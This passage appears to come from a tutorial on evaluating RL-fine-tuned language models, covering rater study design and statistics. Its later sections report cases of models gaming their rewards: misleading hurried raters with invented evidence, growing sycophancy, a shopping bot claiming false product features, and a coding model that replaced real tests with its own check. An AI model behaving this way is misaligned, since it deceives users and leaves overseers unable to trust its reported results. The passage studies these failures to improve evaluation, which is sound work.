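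A general benchmark may not detect what a model has learned to exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to a judge by giving a bonus of 0.5 to answers with a chosen feature, such as self-praise. A model trained on instruction-following tasks with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 on a test of that skill, while one trained without the bonus scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to general questions, the model trained with the bonus scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shared some of the preferences that training had exploited.

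Checking a judge against human labels helps only if the labels cover the outputs it will score, because a judge can be accurate on ordinary answers and still overrate those of a model trained against a similar judge. The experts who checked Mahmoud and colleagues' panel labelled answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from the models the team trained. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested its judge on HealthBench's existing labels, where it agreed with physicians slightly less than they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65). The gap was largest on the criteria for complex responses (0.45 against 0.57).

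Human labels on a random sample of each model's outputs can correct for this. If J is the judge's verdict and H is a person's, an estimate of the true pass rate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(H_j-J_j),$$

where N is the number of outputs that the judge scored and n is the number in the labelled sample. Suppose the judge passes 60% of the initial model's outputs and 75% of the fine-tuned model's. If the labels show that it is 5 points too generous to the initial model and 20 points too generous to the fine-tuned one, both corrected rates are 55%, and the apparent gain disappears. Using only labels from the initial model would put the fine-tuned model's rate at 70%. With 200 independent labels per model, and if all the judge's errors are wrongful passes, sampling the labels adds a standard error of about 3 points to the difference between the models.

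## How should people judge the fine-tuned model?

Human labels can correct an automatic judge only if the labellers can recognise the faults that matter. Human judgement is slow and expensive, but early experiments that used automatic metrics as rewards show why developers need it.

### Scores that rose while readers saw no gain

In 2016, Google's developers trained a neural translation system on human translations, then applied reinforcement learning with a sentence-level variant of BLEU as the reward. The system's BLEU score rose on an English–French test, but raters found the translations no better than before.

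A year later, Paulus and colleagues trained a summarisation model on ROUGE, a metric that counts the words and word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary. Training on ROUGE alone produced summaries that scored high but that people found hard to read. Readers preferred a version trained on both ROUGE and imitation of human summaries, although it scored lower. Gehrmann describes this as a common problem at the time. Rewards that counted shared words led models to write disfluent text, and researchers responded by mixing in the original training objective or adding more rewards by hand.

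A reward model trained on people's choices can fail in the same way as BLEU and ROUGE, though it is much less crude. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained one on choices between summaries, optimised summarisation models against it to different degrees, and asked raters to judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavy optimisation made them worse, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Gao and colleagues later found the same rise and fall using a gold reward model in place of people. Raters, like automatic judges, should therefore see output from several saved versions of a model, not only the last.

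### What to ask, and about which prompts

Raters who are asked which answer is better have to decide for themselves what "better" means. One may reward accuracy and another a friendly tone. A model can also become more convincing without becoming more correct, so it is safer to ask raters separately whether each answer is right and which one they would rather receive.

Different models can win on different questions. *RIFT* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked people to compare simulated rooms that six coding agents had built from single photographs. Claude Opus 5.5 won 93% of decided votes on how well the scene matched the photograph, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 88%. On whether a robot could open the doors and drawers, GPT-6 Astra led by 91% to 72%. A single question about overall quality would have hidden this difference.

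The prompts should be a random sample of real user requests, drawn before anyone has seen the outputs. If rare requests carry high stakes, the evaluator can sample more of them and report their results separately. The prompts must also be new to the model. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) give a workable test in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. They removed a training prompt if it matched an evaluation prompt exactly, or if the two shared word sequences and a distinctive detail such as a quoted title or a name. This removed only 27 of 12,999 prompts. They ignored looser similarities because any two requests for an essay share many phrases.

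### The right opponent

Raters should compare the fine-tuned model with the model as it was just before reinforcement learning, because comparing it with an older or weaker model makes the gain from reinforcement learning look larger. For example, in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,000 example answers, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward derived from the same examples. With a language model as the judge, the final model won 85.8% of decided comparisons with the original Instruct model, but the supervised version had already won 79.0% before any reinforcement learning.

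If win probabilities follow the logistic formula used to fit reward models, the two figures imply that the final model would beat the supervised one about 62% of the time. The 6.8-point difference between the figures is not itself a win rate. Comparing the two models directly would test the 62% estimate without relying on the formula.

### Hidden identities and random order

Raters should not know which model wrote which answer. The evaluator should remove model names and show only what a user would see, as Weng and colleagues do when they strip out a model's private reasoning before scoring its answers. Raters can still identify a model by its style. If the fine-tuned model opens most of its stories with the same line, they will soon recognise it. Giving each rater fewer pairs makes this less likely.

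The order of the answers also needs control, since people, like automatic judges, may favour the one they read first. Randomising the order is enough in a large study, but with only 30 pairs it has about a 10% chance of putting one of the two models first at least 20 times. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by balancing the order across its 30 pairs.

A rater who sees one answer from each model can't notice that the fine-tuned model gives nearly the same answer every time. If variety matters to users, the evaluator should also show raters several answers from each model to the same prompt and ask which set is more useful.

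### Choices, ratings and ties

Choosing between two answers is usually easier than scoring each one, and it can reveal small differences that a coarse scale would miss. But the preferred answer may still not be good enough, as when both models recommend a dangerous dose. Raters can therefore also mark each answer as acceptable or not.

Human judges also need a tie option, because forcing a choice between equally good answers only adds noise. As with automatic judges, the evaluator should report the number of ties, because how they are counted can greatly change the headline figure. Weng and colleagues had three people compare answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B before and after reinforcement learning, on 150 prompts from three benchmarks. Four language models judged the same pairs. The table shows wins for the fine-tuned model and includes two of the four model judges.

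| Rater | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins among all pairs | Wins among decided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 77 | 58 | 15 | 51% | 84% |
| Person 2 | 82 | 51 | 17 | 55% | 83% |
| Person 3 | 68 | 70 | 12 | 45% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90 | 38 | 22 | 60% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93 | 35 | 22 | 62% | 81% |

Person 3 gave the fewest wins but the highest win rate among pairs that weren't ties. The people and the model judges seem to disagree when ties are included in the total, but they agree closely when ties are left out, so they mostly disagree about how often the two answers were equally good. For Person 1, counting each tie as half a win gives a third win rate, 71%.

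### Expertise, time and tools

The best raters for questions of taste are people like the intended users. Gehrmann cites evidence that raters' culture and experience can lead to very different preferences, so a convenient group of colleagues may not represent a model's users. Raters who judge factual accuracy need to know the subject or be able to check the facts. Gehrmann reports that existing metrics and reward models already often outperform non-expert raters. Adding more such raters would do little to correct an automatic judge.

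Reinforcement learning can make raters' work harder by making answers longer. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, answers nearly tripled in length, and an old and a new answer together come to about 1,300 words. Reading both takes five or six minutes at 240 words a minute, so 780 comparisons take about 70 hours, not counting time to check facts. Raters who are paid by the pair or have a strict time limit will probably skim, and a long answer may then win because it looks thorough.

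Raters need tools that let them check what they are asked to judge. They must be able to open a cited source to judge whether it supports a claim, and to run a program to judge it. Without these tools, they can only say how well supported or how competent the answer looks.

### How many comparisons are enough?

Suppose the fine-tuned model's true win rate is p, and the evaluator wants to tell it from 50%. With a two-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of independent decided comparisons needed is approximately

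$$n=\frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{0.25}+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}.$$

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The last column of the table assumes that 40% of comparisons end in ties and that the evaluator leaves them out.

| True win rate | Decided comparisons needed | All comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 8,200 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,300 |
| 60% | 190 | 320 |
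| 70% | 47 | 78 |

Halving the advantage roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. One of Wiliński and colleagues' experiments was too small to reliably detect the advantage it measured. They used their reward to choose the best of 16 answers, then had a language model compare it with another answer from the same 16. On 400 prompts for adult users, the chosen answer won 185 comparisons, lost 157 and tied 58. Excluding ties, it won 54.1% of the time, but the 95% interval runs from 48.8% to 59.3%, so the answers may have been equally good. Reliably detecting a true win rate of 54% would take about 1,200 decided comparisons.

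Their intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual standard error when samples are small or win rates are extreme:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

Here p̂ is the observed win rate, n the number of decided comparisons, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

### Why three votes on one prompt are not three comparisons

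An evaluator can't reach 780 comparisons by having three people judge each of 260 prompts. If the fine-tuned model happened to write a poor answer to one prompt, all three will tend to vote against it. Their votes provide better evidence about that pair of answers but say nothing about other prompts. If n prompts each get m votes, and two votes on the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, the votes are worth about

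$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent comparisons. With a correlation of 0.5, the 780 votes on 260 prompts are worth only 390. Even an unlimited number of raters could not raise the figure above 520. Reaching 780 with three raters per prompt would take 520 prompts and 1,560 votes, twice as many votes as with one rater per prompt.

If rater time is the main limit, it is better to use one rater for most prompts and several for a random subset, which is enough to measure agreement. Collecting several votes per prompt is more useful when prompts are scarce or individual raters make many mistakes. In either case, the evaluator should calculate uncertainty by resampling prompts with all their votes. If a few people do most of the rating, their personal tastes add further uncertainty.

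The same problem arises when outputs appear in several pairs. Wu and colleagues collected 300 judgements on 150 pairs of rooms, but the pairs came from only 60 rooms, built from ten photographs. Each agent received 100 votes on its ten rooms, so it could lose up to ten votes because of one badly built room. None of these calculations covers the variation between training runs, which researchers can measure only by repeating the training.

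### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before any rater starts, the evaluator should write down the main question, the number of prompts, how ties will be counted and the reasons for which a rater can be excluded. Otherwise it's easy to choose whatever makes the result look best. Person 1's votes alone could be reported as a win rate of 51%, 71% or 84%.

Stopping early causes a similar error. Suppose a team tests its results after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as a difference is significant at the 5% level. Two identical models will then appear different about 14% of the time. A team that wants to look early can use a stricter threshold at each look, if it sets the thresholds beforehand. Asking three separate questions also makes a false positive more likely, so the team should state in its plan which question decides the result.

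### Two human checks from 2026

Weng and colleagues' check follows much of this protocol. Raters compared the fine-tuned model's answers with the initial model's, in random order and without knowing which model wrote which. Person 1 preferred the fine-tuned model's answer 77 times and the initial model's 15 times, so the 95% interval for the fine-tuned model's win rate among decided pairs is about 75% to 90%. This is strong evidence that Person 1 would prefer the fine-tuned model's answers on similar prompts, and the other two raters' votes are almost as lopsided.

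The study's three raters were non-experts recruited internally. They gave one overall verdict that covered factual accuracy, completeness, helpfulness and writing quality, so the fine-tuned model may have won on style alone. The prompts came from benchmarks, so the result may not hold for ordinary users. Weng and colleagues call the study a diagnostic check and say that finer conclusions would need a larger study with experts.

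Zhu and colleagues tested a deep research agent, a model that searches for sources and writes a long report with citations. They collected 30 pairs of reports, each with one report from their own model, DeepRubric-8B, and one from its closest rival, DR Tulu-8B. Three people with research experience judged every pair on three questions without knowing which model wrote which report. The table gives the majority votes as results for DeepRubric-8B, with Wilson intervals for the decided pairs.

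| Question | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate among decided pairs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual support | 15 | 8 | 7 | 68% | 47–84% |
| Citation quality | 11 | 12 | 7 | 61% | 39–80% |
| Overall preference | 12 | 10 | 8 | 60% | 39–78% |

All three intervals include 50%, and the three results aren't independent evidence, because the same people judged the same reports. Zhu and colleagues take them only as a sign that the human and automatic verdicts point in the same direction. Even that reading is generous for overall preference, because a study with 20 decided pairs would detect a true win rate of 60% only about 13% of the time.

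The human check also does not show whether reinforcement learning improved either model, because both had been trained with it. The check compares two training recipes, whose models had almost identical average benchmark scores of 68.3 and 68.2.

The automatic evaluation is better evidence on that point. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B graded the reports during training, while Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-4.1-mini each graded answers on one of the three benchmarks used afterwards. Zhu and colleagues also kept the benchmarks' questions, criteria and reference material out of training. The average score rose from 60.8 after supervised training to 68.3 after reinforcement learning, so the gain does not depend on the training judge's particular errors. It may still depend on faults that all four judges share, or on the benchmarks' use of rubrics and citation scores similar to those in the training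 reward. People could test for this by comparing the model's reports with the supervised model's, but they would need far more than 30 pairs.

### When raters cannot see the fault

Raters may disagree because the outputs are equally good, because the question is vague, or because they cannot see the fault. Wu and colleagues' study illustrates the last problem. Two of the five raters judged each pair of rooms. They saw the same images for both questions, including pictures of a simulated robot at work. Scene quality is mostly visible in such images, but a door can jam because of a gap of less than a centimetre.

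| Measure | Scene quality | Robot readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters gave the same verdict | 69.3% | 48.0% |
| Ties among all votes | 24% | 41% |
| Cohen's kappa, lowest to highest rater pair | 0.40 to 0.69 | −0.15 to 0.38 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If both raters chose win, tie and loss equally often, they would agree 33% of the time by chance. An observed agreement of 48% would then give a kappa of only 0.22, and 69.3% would give 0.54. On robot readiness, three pairs of raters agreed less often than expected by chance.

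Average ratings can be useful even when agreement is low. The raters' overall ranking of the six agents on robot readiness had a correlation of 0.94 with the automatic scores. Their preference for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5 also matched the simulation, in which the robot opened 15 of 16 parts in GPT-6 Astra's rooms and 11 of 16 in Claude's. But with only six agents and large differences between them, a ranking can be correct even if many individual judgments are wrong. The difference between one model's outputs before and after training may be much smaller.

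High agreement between raters can also mislead if they share an error. Gehrmann had language models judge whether articles supported their summaries. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters. Yet none of the language models tested matched more than about 74% of the human labels.

An evaluator can test whether raters notice a fault by planting it. Zhu and colleagues tested their rubrics this way. They replaced three to five facts, such as names or dates, in each of 750 reports with plausible errors. An AI judge using their rubrics scored the original report higher in about 94% of pairs, compared with 87% for rubrics built from an ordinary search. An evaluator could mix similar pairs into a human study. If raters choose the altered report as often as the original, their votes on accuracy don't show which report is more accurate, even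 if the raters agree with each other.

### When to measure instead of asking

People's opinions add little when a test can establish the property directly. Evaluators should run programs against tests and proofs through a proof checker. In Wu and colleagues' study, simulation revealed faults that were nearly impossible to see. Some doors looked right and stood still, but caught on their frames as soon as they moved. Claude Opus 5.5 included 95.5% of the doors and drawers it should have modelled, but the robot could open only 84.0% of them, and 82.0% when it had to rely on its grip alone.

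Where no automatic test exists, experts can often check an output themselves. An engineer can follow a repair procedure to see whether it works, and a pharmacist can check each dose against a reference. This takes longer than asking experts which answer they prefer, so it suits a smaller sample of the cases where an error would do the most harm. Ordinary users are still the right judges of whether an explanation is clear or a story is enjoyable.

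An evaluation can also measure the wrong thing. Wu and colleagues trained one robot controller in a room that an agent had built and another in a version that people had corrected. When each was tested in its own simulated room, the first succeeded 60% of the time and the second 50%. On a real robot, the first succeeded in 5 of 30 trials and the second in 9 of 30. That is too few trials to establish which controller is better in practice, but enough to show that both simulated success rates were far too high as forecasts for the real robot.

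## Can training teach a model to win over its human evaluators?

Human raters make some predictable mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that raters overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A reward model trained on such judgements learns to score those features highly, and reinforcement learning then makes them more common. If developers have similar people judge the result in similar conditions, the model gets credit for the same features again, so the evaluation is not independent of the training reward.

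### How a small bias grows

Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases it. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let a be 1 if a reply agrees with the user and 0 if it does not. For the ideal solution of the KL-regularised objective,

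$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[a]-\mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}[a]=\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(a,\,e^{r/\beta}\big).$$

The left side is the change in how often the model agrees. It is positive if the initial model's agreeing replies have a higher average exp(r/β) than its other replies. With light training, comparing their average rewards is enough.

Suppose raters prefer the reply that agrees with the user in 60% of pairs, and the initial model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time and corrects it otherwise. The logistic formula converts this preference into a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Ideal training then raises the rate of agreement to 39% at β = 1, 49% at β = 0.5 and 96% at β = 0.1. If raters with the same preference compare the β = 0.1 model with the initial one, choosing at random when both replies agree or both correct the user, the fine-tuned model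 wins about 57% of the time, although it corrects the user on only 4% of these prompts, down from 70%.

In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, reward gaps were common, and the direction of the gap predicted whether agreement rose or fell. They also show that a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can turn a fall in agreement into a rise as training gets heavier. A cautious trial run may therefore show no increase in sycophancy even if a longer run would.

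### Approval rose and correctness did not

Wen and colleagues tested real raters on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the problem's tests.

The team trained two models for the reading task. One used a "task-specific" reward model, fitted to people's judgements of such arguments, and the other used a "general" one, fitted to users' choices between two models' replies on the website Chatbot Arena. There were too few human judgements of programs, so the team designed the programming reward to imitate raters. Raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward checked only whether a program passed the two easiest tests. Its correlation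 with raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one rater and another.

For each task, the raters judged the models' answers to 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which model had written which answer. On the reading task, 35 native English speakers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. On the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per answer and could run their own tests. An answer counted as approved if the rater was more than 50% confident it was correct.

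The team calculated false approval, the share of wrong answers that raters approved, only on questions that both models got wrong. Without this restriction, a model that failed only on harder questions might seem more misleading just because errors on those questions are harder to spot.

| Measure | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
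| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False approval, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more than half the time.

Approval depends on correctness and on how well raters recognise it:

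$$A = c\,t+(1-c)\,f,$$

where A is the approval rate, c the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that raters approve, and f the rate of false approval. With invented figures, if half the answers are correct and raters approve 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, approval is 50%. Raising false approval to 65% lifts it to 62.5%. A model that got every answer right would reach only 60%, so an evaluator who looked only at approval would choose the misleading model over the perfect one.

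Something similar happened when the team trained models directly on true correctness. On 160 of the questions, correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, this reward did not improve the explanations, which left many raters unsure.

Raters' comments help explain the errors. When the initial model argued for a wrong answer on the reading task, it often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence, while the fine-tuned model argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Made-up statistics in one argument completely persuaded a rater. The fine-tuned model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complex logic, so raters relied on their own tests. Some programs passed all of those tests but failed most of the official ones.

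The increases in false approval were measured on about 100 questions per task, but they are 2.7 to 3.5 standard errors if the judgements are independent. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, and programmers spent slightly longer on the fine-tuned model's work, so the increases don't come from a few careless people. However, raters had three minutes for a passage that would take about fifteen to read, so they could only look up parts of it. The reading results therefore apply to hurried raters, and the study did not test whether more time would have helped.

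### Faults in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, were building on the reading experiment when they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. This happened because the code cut each story to a few hundred tokens before the model saw it. They had GPT-4o check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it rated about 86–88% of examples as insufficient. GPT-4o answered 92–95% of the questions correctly from the full stories, so its ratings are probably a fair guide.

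The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it had almost no way to reward correctness and mostly scored how plausible the argument sounded. The language model usually couldn't work out the right answer either, so it could mainly learn to be persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup that used the general reward. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose too. In the original setup, accuracy had stayed close to 50%, the level expected from guessing.

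Chandna and colleagues report that the original team limited the reward model's information by design. The team argued that people with little time can't check a long text against every answer, and that judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other information to help them, and that the 2024 paper never mentions these choices. A table in the paper's appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the story, but the main text does not discuss the omission or the shortened stories. Raters in the human study could consult the passage, so even hurried raters could check evidence that the reward model did not have.

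The re-examination is also limited, because the team repaired only one of the three settings. They did not repeat the human study, so we don't know how often raters would approve the repaired model's errors. The new prompts also gave the reward model a direct check on invented evidence that the original lacked, by marking which quotations matched the story word for word. For programming, the team found that the original setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not retrain that model.

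One of the team's results also weakens its explanation. The team kept the new model and the reasoning step but again withheld the story from the reward model and shortened it for the language model. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, and the team defines reward hacking as such a fall. The two faults therefore cannot fully explain the original pattern, although the team's summary suggests that they do. But a reward that rises while accuracy stays near chance is still close to what Wen and colleagues warned about.

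The original experiment still shows that people approved more wrong answers after this training. It is much weaker evidence of how often ordinary training has that effect, because a competent developer would normally give the models the text they are asked about.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, is a clearer case of approval misleading developers. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

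Before release, the model did well on most offline tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares how separate groups of users respond to different versions of a product. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

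The A/B test could not expose the fault because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and patterns of use. If users approve of flattery, it raises both the reward in training and the approval rate in the test. Random assignment makes the test good evidence that the update caused the extra approval, but not that the approved replies were better for users.

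The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that one version of the model won in A/B tests because users returned more often, but that the team responsible for the model's behaviour found it too sycophantic and advised against release. OpenAI, however, says its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. In both accounts, people who used the model at length noticed a problem that the metrics did not show.

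Removing user ratings from the reward would not fully solve this problem. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* points out that a company that releases only the updates that win an A/B test is already optimising for whatever the test measures. Choosing the winner from several candidates works like best-of-n sampling, but it selects among whole models instead of replies.

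### A live test that measured the reward

OpenAI published no figures from its A/B test, but Meta did for a similar experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would mark a reply with a heart. They then trained three models, giving this score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

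| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages that included "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The more heavily trained model learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, sometimes in every turn. Both trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

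The live test confirmed the reward model's prediction that real users would give more hearts. But only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so a 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies and shows little about the other replies. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on experts' choices. By the logistic formula, its fall from 1.53 to 1.28 implies that such experts would prefer the untrained version's reply about 56% of the time.

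Han and colleagues had good reasons to trust the signal beforehand. Across ten earlier models, the predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. People who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. Neither result shows that training for hearts serves users, because the ten models had not been optimised for hearts, and satisfied people may both give hearts and come back. The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so neither its score nor the rate of hearts could be trusted to detect a loss of accuracy.

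### Evaluations that can detect the problem

An evaluator can measure how often raters approve wrong answers by including questions with known answers in any human study. If raters approve the fine-tuned model's answers more often than the original model's on questions that both got wrong, the fine-tuned model's higher approval on open-ended prompts is also suspect. The questions should resemble the real task, because raters who can spot a bad program may still miss bad medical advice.

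Experts without a time limit can judge tasks that have no answer key. The reading benchmark's answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. Giving the same outputs to hurried and unhurried raters would also show how much of a model's approval depends on raters being rushed. If the fine-tuned model's lead shrinks as raters get more time, it was probably winning partly because its outputs looked better than they were. Experts can be misled too, so the sample they judge also needs some questions with known answers.

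When the value of advice depends on what happens next, raters should judge it after they know the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot and simulated customers. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8.

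When customers rated the chatbot immediately, training raised their satisfaction while the true score fell below zero. For example, the chatbot learned to claim that televisions had a resolution they lacked. When customers saw a simulated outcome before rating, both satisfaction and the true score rose. A language model simulated the customers in the main experiments, but Liang and colleagues report that the method also improved both measures in a study with people.

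Real conversations provide similar evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 500,000 user-rated interactions with the Claude assistant. Replies that risked distorting a user's beliefs or taking over personal decisions received more thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the model's words against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted and then regretting it. Part of that difference is due to the method, since expressions of regret helped to identify these cases. Still, users can mark down only the harm they notice, so someone who still holds a false belief has no reason to complain about it.

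A reward model does not have to copy this bias. Sharma and colleagues also used a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to pick from up to 32 replies to each of 360 test prompts. Picking from more replies barely changed the share of chosen replies that risked these harms. The prompts were synthetic and designed to provoke such replies, so the result may not hold for ordinary use.

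A delayed measure can also mislead if the model influences which cases are measured. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding model trained on users' responses. In an A/B test, its edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, a better sign of quality than an immediate rating. At one point, however, the model learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it never wrote. If a model attempts only easy edits, users could keep a larger share of them even though it does less useful work, so the evaluator should also report how many edits the model made and how many requests it completed.

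Sycophancy needs its own test because none of these designs isolates the effect of the user's opinion. The evaluator asks each question three times: once with no opinion from the user, once after the user suggests a wrong answer, and once after the user suggests the right one. The figures below are invented.

| What the user suggests | Wrong answers, initial model | Wrong answers, fine-tuned model |
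|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 15% |
| A wrong answer | 30% | 45% |
| The right answer | 15% | 5% |

The fine-tuned model is more accurate than the initial model when the user makes no suggestion. But a wrong suggestion adds 30 points to its error rate, compared with 10 for the initial model, so it has become more sycophantic. The last row would reveal the opposite fault, because a model that contradicted every user would do well after wrong suggestions and badly after right ones. To test for sycophancy in matters of taste, the evaluator can ask the model for its opinion of the same poem twice, presenting it once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the praise.

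## Can the model or its developers end up gaming the test itself?

A model can fool a human rater with a convincing but wrong answer, or an automatic checker with a program that exploits a fault in it. Reinforcement learning sometimes teaches a model to exploit such faults, and the model may do the same in any evaluation with a similar checker. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Developers can also distort a test by using its score to make so many choices that they gradually optimise the score itself.

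### Learning to satisfy the checker

A 2025 coding testbed shows how quickly a model can learn to cheat. Its designers trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems and rewarded it for passing the tests. They left a fault in the setup that let a solution replace the real tests with its own check, and the prompt didn't mention this fault. They counted a solution as hacked if it passed its own check but failed the real tests.

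Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time. In every training run with the fault, hacking became the dominant behavior within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, 79% of the model's solutions to the evaluation problems were hacked, and another 14% were correct but still included an attempt to replace the check. An evaluator who reused the training check would have counted all the hacked solutions as successes, although at most 21% of solutions passed the true tests.

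Copies of the model trained on the same problems without the fault hacked almost none of the evaluation problems, even though they could have exploited the fault there. This is good evidence that the faulty reward taught the model to hack. It doesn't show that the model learned to cheat in general, because training and evaluation used the same kind of fault.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a broader testbed with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of fault. Each kind has its own weak checker, and a secure checker scores the same solutions. The gap between the two scores measures hacking, although it also includes honest attempts with bugs that the weak checker missed. During reinforcement learning, Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned hacking very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. One possible reason the 2025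 testbed gave a different result is that all its training problems had the same fault, so a model that found it once could exploit it in every problem.

The EleutherAI team then gave models supervised training on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B could both apply what they had learned to the new kinds, each finding about 35% of the exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. Because the training was supervised, the result is indirect evidence about habits learned through reinforcement learning.

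### Cheating by released models

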